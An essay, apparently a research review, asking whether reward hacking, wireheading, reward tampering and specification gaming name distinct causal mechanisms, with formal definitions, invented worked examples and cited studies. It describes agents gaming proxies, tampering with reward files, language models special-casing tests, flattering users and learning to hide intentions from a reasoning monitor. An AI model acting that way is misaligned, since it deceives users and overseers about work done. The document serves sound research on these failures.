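# Do reward hacking, wireheading, tampering and specification gaming name distinct failure mechanisms?

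## The four terms and what would make them distinct

An AI system trained or instructed to achieve a high score sometimes gets it without doing what people wanted. Researchers have four names for such failures. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reward hacking means getting a high score from an imperfect measure in a way nobody intended. Reward tampering occurs when a system improperly influences the process that produces its score. Wireheading occurs when a system directly controls its own reward signal.

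Writers disagree about how these terms relate. Some treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe reward hacking as "also known as specification gaming", and the essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* uses the two terms interchangeably. Others treat one term as a broad class that includes the others, but they disagree about which term is the broad one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses reward hacking as the broad class, which includes "reward gaming" and reward tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also places specification gaming and reward tampering under reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, instead use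 specification gaming as the broad class and treat tampering as one of the problems within it. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) likewise calls tampering "an advanced form of specification gaming".

Researchers also classify wireheading differently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) counts it as a subset of reward hacking, whereas *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) places it within the type of reward tampering that corrupts the program computing the reward.

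Shihab and colleagues equate reward hacking with specification gaming, but then divide reward hacking into six categories that include specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading. Their examples of tampering include an agent that modifies the code calculating its reward, and those of wireheading include direct modification of the reward signal. The two categories are hard to tell apart, since the description of tampering already covers manipulation of the signal.

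Part of this disagreement is harmless. Everitt and colleagues point out that reward hacking and specification gaming cover unintended reward obtained for any reason, while tampering is one way of obtaining it. Tampering can therefore fall under the broader terms, much as arson is one kind of fire. Whether the ways of obtaining unintended reward differ in a way that would matter to an engineer is a question about causes, which clearer definitions won't answer.

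### Agents, rewards and proxies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns each situation into an action; in a chatbot, the policy picks the next words. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, so a small loss now can be worth taking for a larger gain later.

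All of that happens in training. In deployment, the period of use after training, the policy usually stays fixed, though some systems go on learning. A chatbot that cheats on a user's test in deployment therefore gets no reward for it, and *confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that such cheating should have its own name.

A true reward would correctly measure performance on the intended task. Designers rarely have one, so they substitute an imperfect score, called a proxy reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists familiar proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code.

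A proxy reward can leave things out and still do no harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simple example of a house that has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so training on it could lead the robot to a worse policy. If the proxy instead gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

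### The reward process, link by link

Everitt and colleagues use "reward process" for the system that supplies an agent with reward. It typically includes sensors and a program that computes the reward from their data, and sometimes a way for the user to update the program. To compare failures, it helps to also include what somebody wanted, which comes before the reward process, and the change in the agent, which comes after it. An invented example is a robot that cleans a living room while a camera on a shelf films the floor.

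| Link | In the cleaning robot | One thing that can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | The owner wants the dirt gone from the living room. | The owner has never decided whether a child's half-built brick castle is mess. |
| Written objective | The designer writes: one point whenever no dirt is visible on the floor. | The robot sweeps the dirt under the rug. |
| Task environment | The robot works among real furniture, with a heating duct in the floor. | Nobody knew that the duct's cover was loose, and the robot pushes dirt down it. |
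| Measurement | The camera photographs the floor after each run. | The robot shoves a chair in front of the lens. |
| Evaluator | A program counts specks of dirt in the photograph. | The program cannot tell beige dust from beige carpet, and the robot learns to leave the beige dust. |
| Recorded reward | The program writes the score to a file. | The robot, which shares a network with the file, writes in a perfect score. |
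| Update of the agent | A learning algorithm reads the file and adjusts the policy. | A timing error pairs each score with the previous run, so the algorithm strengthens the wrong behaviour. |

Five of the seven mishaps end with a high score and an owner who would object on finding out. In the other two, the robot may behave badly because of the undecided owner or the mistimed score, but it has not used a trick to get a high score, and none of the four names fits well.

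The boundary between the written objective and the task environment is not sharp. Dharna and colleagues separate agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, but they describe these categories as somewhat overlapping. The rug and duct examples show this overlap, because an objective that gave points only for dirt in the robot's bin would have prevented both. Krakovna and colleagues go further and count the environment as part of the task specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but a bug in the simulator let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They class this as a misspecified task because the designer had made a wrong assumption about the physics.

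They also observe that every specification has a physical form, whether a program on a computer or a preference in somebody's head, and that an agent acting in the real world might alter it. Their example is a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. So some agents could alter even the intended task, at the head of the chain.

### Three tests

Two terms mark a causal difference to the extent that the failures they name pass three tests. The failures pass the location test if they break different causal links, and the repair test if some intervention removes one but not the other. They pass the prediction test if they require different abilities in the agent or give different warning signs. Each test has precedents in the literature, but writers seldom apply them together.

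*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* sorts cases of tampering by location. An agent might interfere with the human feedback that trains the evaluator, the observations the evaluator receives, the evaluator's code, or the machine register that holds the reward. But location alone is too coarse a distinction. The failure is in the evaluator both when the cleaning robot exploits the speck counter's inability to detect beige dust and when it rewrites the counter to always report zero.

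The two cases need different fixes. Training the speck counter on more photographs of beige dust would correct its blind spot but wouldn't stop the robot from rewriting the program. Locking the program's files would prevent the rewriting, but the blind spot would remain. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says more generally that gaming calls for a more accurate evaluator, while tampering might call for stronger software and hardware around it. Africa and Ting go further, writing that the solutions to wireheading and to present-day reward hacking "differ fundamentally". But actual cases are harder to sort than that phrase suggests. One of their examples of reward hacking, as opposed to wireheading, is a robotic gripper that placed itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. They define wireheading as interference with how rewards are computed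 or observed, and the gripper seems to fit that definition at least as well.

A robot's capabilities help predict which failure to expect. It can learn to sweep dirt under a rug through ordinary trial and error, but writing to the score file requires network access and, barring luck, some understanding of what the file is for. Everitt and colleagues judged in 2021 that the agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and expected the problem to grow with capability. Shihab and colleagues built a separate detector for the warning signs of each of their six categories. Their detector for specification gaming compares proxy reward with performance on the true objective, while their detector for wireheading checks for unauthorised access to the functions that compute the reward. A failure could easily show one of these signs without the other. But their detector for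 reward tampering flags statistical anomalies such as sudden jumps in reward, which a robot that wrote itself a perfect score could also cause. Judged by warning signs, their distinction between tampering and wireheading looks weak.

### What counts as a separate cause

The test of repair relies on the interventionist account of causation given by the philosopher James Woodward and others, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes. Roughly, X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. A barometer's reading is correlated with storms, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm, because air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

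The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it alone sets the value of X and affects Y only through X. Whatever caused the intervention must not influence Y by another path, and Y's other causes must stay as they were. Giving patients a drug can fail this standard, because taking a pill may help them whatever it contains. Repairs to AI systems often fail it too. If engineers fit a second camera and retrain the robot on a new objective in the same week, and the false scores stop, nobody knows which change stopped them.

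Africa and Ting ran an experiment that comes close to the ideal. They trained two small language models on simple tasks and had them grade their own answers. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model graded itself from the same prompt, but an external check on the answer set the reward. On a summarisation task scored from 0 to 1, self-grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it did not. Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed about 40% of the inflation. The rest must have another source, which Africa and Ting take to be ordinary overconfidence.

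The computer scientist Judea Pearl, discussed in the same encyclopedia entry, treats distinct causal mechanisms as autonomous, meaning roughly that one can disrupt each without disrupting the rest. If rug-sweeping and score-writing are distinct in this sense, it should be possible to fix each without fixing the other. A fix that removes both tells us much less about whether they are distinct, because unplugging the robot would end every failure in the table without showing that they were all the same failure.

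### Lumping and splitting

A clear causal difference between failures may still not deserve its own name. Philosophers treat this as a question about natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in the world and not only in our vocabulary. On one popular account, a kind is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because of some shared mechanism. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies this account to medicine. A disease's underlying bodily mechanism explains why its symptoms, response to treatment and prognosis tend to go together. The three tests set a similar standard for reward failures, with a broken link in the role of the bodily mechanism.

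Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, raised a difficulty for this picture by arguing that convention helps decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. The commentary *In Response to Craver* (2016) quotes him on the last point, where he argues that what belongs to a mechanism depends on its relevance "to the phenomena that we seek to predict, explain, and control". It also reports his worry that too abstract a description hides real subtypes, while too fine a description puts every instance in its own kind. If the description is only "high score, task undone", all four terms name one mechanism. Sweeping dirt under the rug and sweeping it under the sofa count as two mechanisms if the description includes the furniture.

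Finding separate mechanisms does not always require splitting a category. Neuroscientists divided memory into kinds after studying patients such as Henry Molaison, whose case indicated that conscious recall of facts and events relies on different brain structures from other forms of memory. *Dissociable realization and kind splitting* (Craver, 2004) uses that division as one of two test cases to explore the limits of inferring separate kinds from separate mechanisms.

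This does not make classification arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) treats as roughly the default the view that our interests select the phenomenon to explain, but which parts and activities are relevant to it is then a matter of fact. The cleaning robot's owner can choose whether to care about the rug, but not whether a new objective would stop the robot from using it.

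The literature on reward already shows this dependence on purpose. Skalse and colleagues call the distinction between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering, provided that the state of the world it scores includes the tampering's effects. Grouping the two together therefore makes sense for proving theorems about when a proxy and a true reward can disagree, as they do, but an engineer choosing between retraining the speck counter and locking its files has good reason to separate them.

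## Specification gaming and reward hacking as defined by their outcome

Most definitions of specification gaming and reward hacking describe an outcome without specifying how the system reached it. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over so that its bottom face was on top, and collected the reward without stacking anything.

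Besides the training environment, they count the reward function and any auxiliary rewards that help the agent learn as part of the task specification. On this reading, almost anything a designer builds or takes for granted belongs to the specification, and the causes they list are correspondingly varied:

- Designers often add shaping rewards, which pay for steps on the way to the goal, and a badly chosen one can change which policy is best.
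- The description of the final outcome may be incomplete. The Lego reward should also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.
- People who give feedback can make mistakes, as they did with the gripper that hovered between the camera and the object.
- A reward model, which is a program that learns from human feedback to predict the reward, may generalise poorly to new situations.
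- Designers may hold false assumptions about the environment, for instance that the simulator has no bugs.
- They may also assume wrongly that the agent cannot affect the specification itself, which opens the way to reward tampering.

These causes occur throughout the reward process, so a designer who knows only that an agent has gamed its specification can't tell whether to rewrite the reward, retrain the evaluator, patch the simulator or lock a file.

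The other half of the definition, the intended outcome, is also hard to apply. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move on the fifth line of the board against the champion Lee Sedol. Players normally make that kind of move on the third or fourth line. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on the program, recalling that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move, now known as Move 37, helped AlphaGo win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place it on a spectrum with the flipped Lego block and admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

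Move 37 is an easy case, since DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and it won. The admission matters more when the designer hadn't decided exactly what they wanted. Suppose the Lego researchers had realised that an upside-down block was all they needed. The flip would no longer count as gaming, although nothing about the arm, the reward or the training would have changed. The definition classifies results by how well they match what someone wanted, and the same trial and error produces both welcome and unwelcome surprises. Krakovna and colleagues add that a researcher who only wants to test a learning algorithm can take the flip as a good sign, because the algorithm found a new way to reach the objective it was given.

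### Six sources of reward hacking

Four years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had described reward hacking in nearly the same terms, as solutions that are "valid in some literal sense but don't meet the designer's intent". It distinguished reward hacking from negative side effects, such as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. It then listed six ways reward hacking can arise.

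| Source | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The reward depends on what the agent's imperfect senses show. | A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes. |
| Complicated systems | More code and more available strategies make an exploitable bug more likely. | An agent could in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game *Super Mario*. |
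| Abstract rewards | A neural network has to judge an abstract concept, and some inputs fool it. | An odd input gets an absurdly high score. |
| Goodhart's law | A measure that normally goes along with success stops doing so once the agent optimises it hard. | A robot that earns reward for using bleach pours it down the drain. |
| Feedback loops | Part of the objective amplifies itself. | A system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still. |
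| Environmental embedding | Some physical device computes the reward, and the agent may be able to reach it. | A program that plays a board game tampers with the sensor that counts the score. |

Amodei and colleagues note that many writers call the last row wireheading, and they describe reward hacking as a whole as "a generalization of the wireheading problem". So in 2016 "reward hacking" already covered interference with the reward mechanism as well as badly chosen measures. Writers who now contrast reward hacking with wireheading are using "reward hacking" in a narrower sense.

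Amodei and colleagues also considered the objection that instances of reward hacking have little in common, so designers should just choose a better objective each time. They replied that wrong objectives seem to come from general causes, which researchers could study and reduce. Their own list of remedies suggests that there are several such causes. They recommend careful engineering, such as formal verification, against software bugs. Training the reward function in advance and then freezing it might help where the agent can influence its own reward. They say that making neural networks harder to fool would address only some cases. Capping the maximum reward would prevent rare strategies with enormous rewards, but it wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

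### CoastRunners and hackable rewards

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

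Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as a badly designed shaping reward. Dharna and colleagues also consider the course, and think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. Both diagnoses can be right, because either rewarding progress or making targets stay down once hit would have removed the incentive to circle.

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

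J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that some change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The following numbers for CoastRunners are invented, except for the 20% by which circling outscores ordinary human play.

| Policy | Points per minute (proxy reward) | Progress per minute (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Sit at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Play like an ordinary human | 100 | 6 |
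| Race by a route with many targets | 110 | 8 |
| Race straight for the finish | 80 | 9 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 120 | 0 |

Switching from ordinary play to circling raises the points from 100 to 120 and lowers progress from 6 to 0, so points and progress are hackable. If the game's makers close off the lagoon, the two rewards are still hackable. Switching from the straight race to the route with many targets raises the points from 80 to 110 and lowers progress from 9 to 8, but few people would call that a failure.

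The definition becomes stricter still when policies can involve chance. If the straight race is also removed, the three remaining policies rank in the same order by points as by progress, so the rewards are unhackable on that set. But a boat that sits at the start in one race out of five and takes the route with many targets in the other four averages 88 points and 6.4 units of progress. Ordinary play gets more points but makes less progress, so adding this mixed policy makes the rewards hackable again.

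Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies is rich enough, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that behave almost without randomness. For a finite set of policies, they prove that some unhackable proxy always exists besides the trivial ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this second theorem. Each policy has a tally of how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, and the theorem requires that these tallies not all lie on a single line.

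Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable in realistic settings. They concede that the definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Part of the problem is that the definition is symmetric. A dishwashing robot might in principle have a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. That policy would make the proxy hackable, though a robot is unlikely to find it while learning to wash dishes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that we can't infer from hackability whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

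The formal definition also removes the distinction between reward hacking and side effects. A reward for moving the box ranks the quick route through the vase above the slower route around it, while the owner's true reward ranks the slower route higher, so the two rewards are a hackable pair.

### Doing worse than a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that meets two further conditions. First, it should exclude rewards that were never sensible proxies. If a designer trained an agent on the opposite of the true reward, the true reward would fall, but nobody would say the agent had hacked a proxy. Second, it should set a threshold, because a mediocre result isn't hacking.

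They meet both conditions by using a reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. A proxy qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

To apply this to CoastRunners, suppose that ordinary human play consists of four equally common kinds of minute, again with invented numbers. In one, the player gets 110 points and makes 8 units of progress. The others bring 100 points and 8 units, 100 points and 4 units, and 90 points and 4 units. The averages are 100 and 6, as in the table above. The correlation is the average product of the two deviations from these means, divided by both standard deviations:

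r = [(10 × 2) + (0 × 2) + (0 × −2) + (−10 × −2)] / 4 ÷ (7.07 × 2) ≈ 0.71.

Points are therefore a reasonable proxy for progress when people play in the usual way. The policy that earns the most points is circling, which makes 0 units of progress. This is below the human average of 6, so it is reward hacking. With the lagoon closed, the policy that earns the most points makes 8 units of progress. This is above the human average, so by this definition it is not reward hacking, even though the straight race would have made 9. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accordingly calls the definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

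The drawback is that whether behavior counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of reference. With the same agent, game and reward, the route with many targets becomes reward hacking if the designer compares the agent with experts who average 8.5 units of progress, provided that points and progress are still correlated in expert play.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five settings: traffic control, a simulated pandemic, insulin dosing, language-model training from human feedback, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising the proxy pushed the true reward below the reference level. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars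 on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The definition fits these cases well, and other researchers have adopted it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train agents to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. But the definition was not designed to separate causes, and it counts the tomato robot and the traffic simulation equally as reward hacking. The tomato robot gets extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes falsely appear to be watered. The traffic simulation measures speed accurately, but the designer has chosen the wrong thing to measure.

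### Three ways to get the reward wrong

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divide the category partly by cause. They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments and sorted them by how each departed from the true reward. Their main example is a city that wants short commutes and also wants gentle acceleration to reduce carbon emissions.

- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance. The city might penalise acceleration too lightly.
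- Ontological misspecification: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. The city might measure congestion by average speed when it cares about commute time.
- Scope misspecification: the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. The city might monitor only its highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

A misweighting might be repaired by changing the weights, an ontological error by choosing another quantity, and an error of scope by monitoring more roads. Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single error of scope. Nine cases are too few to show that the type of error predicts the harm.

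The agent's ability also mattered. In a version of the traffic problem where cars merge onto a highway, smaller neural networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. Larger ones stopped their own car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute. The reward had the same flaw in both cases, but only the more capable agents exploited it. Four of the five drops in true reward came with a sudden change in behavior like this one.

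All three types describe a mismatch between the designer's formula and what the designer wants, though an error of scope may begin with a shortage of sensors. The experiments also produced another kind of failure in the Atari game Riverraid, where Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents collected a high reward by exploiting a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running. A different reward might have made the bug useless to them, but a classification of reward formulas does not cover the bug itself, which is a fault in the simulator.

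### One function for every corrupt reward

The most thorough attempt to treat all these failures as one problem is by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from state to state, and a reward for each state. To this they add a corruption function C. In each state s, the agent observes

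observed reward = C_s(true reward).

Wherever the reward process works properly, C_s returns the true reward unchanged. The following cases differ only in where and how C_s changes it.

| Case | What the agent does | What C does |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | It circles in the lagoon. | It turns a true reward of 0 into a high observed reward in the lagoon. |
| Short-circuited sensor | A household robot stands in the shower, where water disrupts its reward sensor. | It turns any true reward into the maximum in the shower. |
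| Wireheading | The agent hijacks the channel that carries its reward. | It returns a reward very different from the true one in the hijacked states. |

This description implies that, without some assumption about what corruption can look like, every agent has a worst-case loss at least half as large as that of the worst possible agent. For any true reward function and any corruption function, with rewards from 0 to 1, there is a second possible world in which every true reward is reversed, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, and the corruption function undoes the reversal before acting as it did in the first world. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and so behaves the same way, which means that the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. For example, the robot in the shower cannot tell whether its shower reward is false or whether that reward is genuine and the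 reward for baking cakes is false.

### Does the same formal problem mean the same failure?

The model suggests an argument for treating boat racing, short circuits and wireheading as a single phenomenon:

1. In each case the agent learns from an observed reward that can differ from the true reward.
2. A corruption function can express any such difference.
3. If two cases have the same states, actions and observed rewards, they give the agent the same learning problem, and it will behave in the same way in both.
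4. Whatever solves that learning problem therefore works in both cases.
5. So the two cases are instances of one phenomenon.

Everitt and colleagues set out to "unify these types of errors", and they write that in the standard model "the source of the corruption is unimportant". They don't claim that the errors have the same cause, though that is a natural further step for anyone who thinks the four terms are interchangeable.

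A corruption function C can express any difference between true and observed reward almost by definition. Everitt and colleagues remark that they could equally have started with a true and an observed reward function and defined C as the difference between them. C therefore describes how wrong the reward is in each state, but not why. They also assume that C stays fixed, and leave open what happens if the agent's actions can change it. The model can represent an agent that rewires its own sensor only if the sensor's condition is part of the state. This is mathematically valid, but it represents an attack on the sensor as a move from one state to another, much as it would represent steering a boat into a lagoon.

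The claim about identical learning problems is sound for an agent that knows only its states, actions and observed rewards, but the argument goes wrong when it moves from the agent's problem to the designer's. Suppose three boat races have the same map and the same observed rewards, and the lagoon always gives the maximum reward. In the first race, the targets in the lagoon keep reappearing. In the second, spray from the lagoon short-circuits the counter that records the points. In the third, the lagoon contains a terminal through which the boat can write its own score. The function C is identical in all three races, and a simple learning agent will head for the lagoon each time.

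The repair is different for each race. The designer of the first can stop the targets from reappearing, the designer of the second can waterproof the counter, and the designer of the third can lock the terminal. None of these repairs would have any effect in the other two races. On the interventionist account, a difference in cause is a difference in what would change if an engineer altered one part of the reward process. A corruption function doesn't include that information, because it specifies only what the agent will observe if nobody alters the process.

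The same thing happened in a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, where designers rewarded teams of agents for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that recovered over time, and the agents learned to let the shields recover so they could damage those enemies again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the designers patched this exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

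*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a mathematical parallel. It concerns agents that plan with a world model, an approximate simulation of their surroundings. The world model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that one can redescribe every such case as reward hacking, by keeping the real environment and constructing a second reward function that reproduces the reversal. The reverse redescription is not always possible, and the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy on a finite set of policies do not guarantee an unexploitable world model. An agent with a perfect reward function and an inaccurate world model can fit the formal description of reward hacking, even though it needs a more accurate world model.

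Everitt and colleagues find that one of their remedies depends on the source of the corruption. They consider agents that can learn about the reward of one state while in another, such as a robot in the kitchen that asks a person how much standing in the shower is worth. If at most q states give corrupt information, the robot can learn the true reward of any state that it can check from a safe state, or from more than 2q states, since most of the answers must then be right. They consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors but say that other sources, such as an irrational human or a mistaken evaluation, probably need different assumptions. In the boat race, for example, the game's scoring rule would assign the lagoon a high reward wherever on the map the agent consulted it, so checking would help only if the agent could ask someone who knew the purpose of the race.

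Other remedies work regardless of the source, and they are the best evidence for treating the failures as one kind. A quantilising agent chooses at random among all the options whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of taking the highest, so it is likely to miss a corrupt state if such states are rare. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with four good squares, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0. A standard learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents averaged true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, although individual runs varied widely.

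Even so, they expect the method to work for different reasons in different cases. In the boat race, a quantilising agent would probably have to give up only about 20% of its observed reward to choose among many policies that win. In wireheading, it might have to give up far more, and it would be protected because the elaborate action sequences that wireheading may require are rare.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose another remedy that does not depend on the cause. They penalise the agent for spending time in situations that the reference policy rarely visits. The theoretical size of the penalty shrinks as the correlation between proxy and true reward approaches 1. Under this penalty, an agent steering a boat would have little reason to enter a lagoon that human players avoid, regardless of why the lagoon produced reward. With the best setting of the penalty, agents did better than the reference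 policy in all five environments, including the traffic simulation and the tomato garden.

The failures in the five environments can still differ, because quantilisation and the penalty only limit how far the agent pursues the observed reward and do not correct the fault in the reward process. How much this matters varies. In the traffic simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands), the best penalised policy reached −1.15, and an agent trained directly on the true reward reached −0.93. In the pandemic simulation, the corresponding figures were −12.26, −10.24 and −2.65, so the penalty prevented the hacking but recovered only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and adding that cost to the reward could recover the rest. The tomato robot needs a different correction, a reward that the sprinkler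 cannot distort.

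## Gaming the training reward and gaming the task in the prompt

The boats, robot arms and simulated cars described above misbehaved during training, when a high score changed what the agent did next. *confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this misspecified-reward exploitation to distinguish it from task gaming, which can also occur in deployment.

Misspecified-reward exploitation happens when training leads a model to score highly on its training reward through a strategy that the developers would rather the reward did not favour. Task gaming happens when a model cheats or takes shortcuts on a task given to it in words. Both involve scoring highly on a proxy in a way that someone did not want, which explains the shared name. In misspecified-reward exploitation, the proxy is the training reward and that person is the developer. In task gaming, the proxy is any measure of success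 that the model knows about, such as a set of tests, and that person is the user.

Misspecified-reward exploitation is a relation between a model, the reward that trained it, and a true reward, if anyone can define one. Nobody can diagnose it by looking at the model alone. Suppose a chatbot praises a terrible poem. This is misspecified-reward exploitation if the training reward favoured flattery, but not if the reward penalised flattery and the chatbot picked up the habit from earlier training text.

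Task gaming can be identified without knowing how the model was trained. If a user asks for a program that sorts lists, and the model writes one that recognises only the three lists in the user's tests, the transcript is enough to show that the model gamed the task. The reader still needs to know what the user wanted, which is not always obvious.

Gaming the training reward and gaming the task in the prompt often occur together. If a training environment rewards a model for passing tests, and the model learns to special-case them, it games both. The essay classifies Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production training as an example of this overlap.

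### Exploiting a reward without cheating on a task

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the essay's main example of misspecified-reward exploitation without task gaming. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would like better. If the preference model scores agreement higher than the developers intended, the chatbot learns to agree. This isn't task gaming, because a user who asks about tax policy and hears their own opinion back hasn't set a test that the chatbot could cheat on.

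The essay's other examples range from trivial to worrying. A chatbot might overuse the word "genuinely" because a preference model rewards it too much. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds something suspicious in its written reasoning, the model might learn to hide its intentions from the monitor.

Sycophancy is a less clear example of gaming the training reward than it looks, because other researchers classify it differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts it as specification gaming during deployment. That makes sense if the user's approval is the score and the model knows it. For example, a chatbot that flatters a user who has promised to rate its answer is gaming a task. The overuse of "genuinely" is a clearer example of gaming the training reward, since the model may not know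 that the word was ever rewarded.

### Cheating after training on honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to produce a cheating model without reinforcing a single cheat. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems with test cases, at least one of which was wrong. In one problem, a test expected the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A correct program fails such a test, so the only way to pass everything is to write in a special exception. The experiment had three steps:

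1. They added a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's request, telling the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the wrong ones. With this prompt the model cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and threw out any remaining cheats, which left 146 examples. A language model did the sorting, and a manual check caught two or three cheats that it had missed.
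3. They trained the model on the honest answers with the system prompt removed.

The trained model cheated significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When Azarbal and colleagues instead kept the system prompt in the training examples, cheating went down, as one would expect from training on honest work.

The likely explanation is that, with the system prompt removed, the examples taught the model to think about passing tests without being told to. Every reasoning trace ended in an honest program, but half of them mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. Some of the effect could also be peculiar to a model learning from its own output, so other models were trained on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. In every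 model, removing the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

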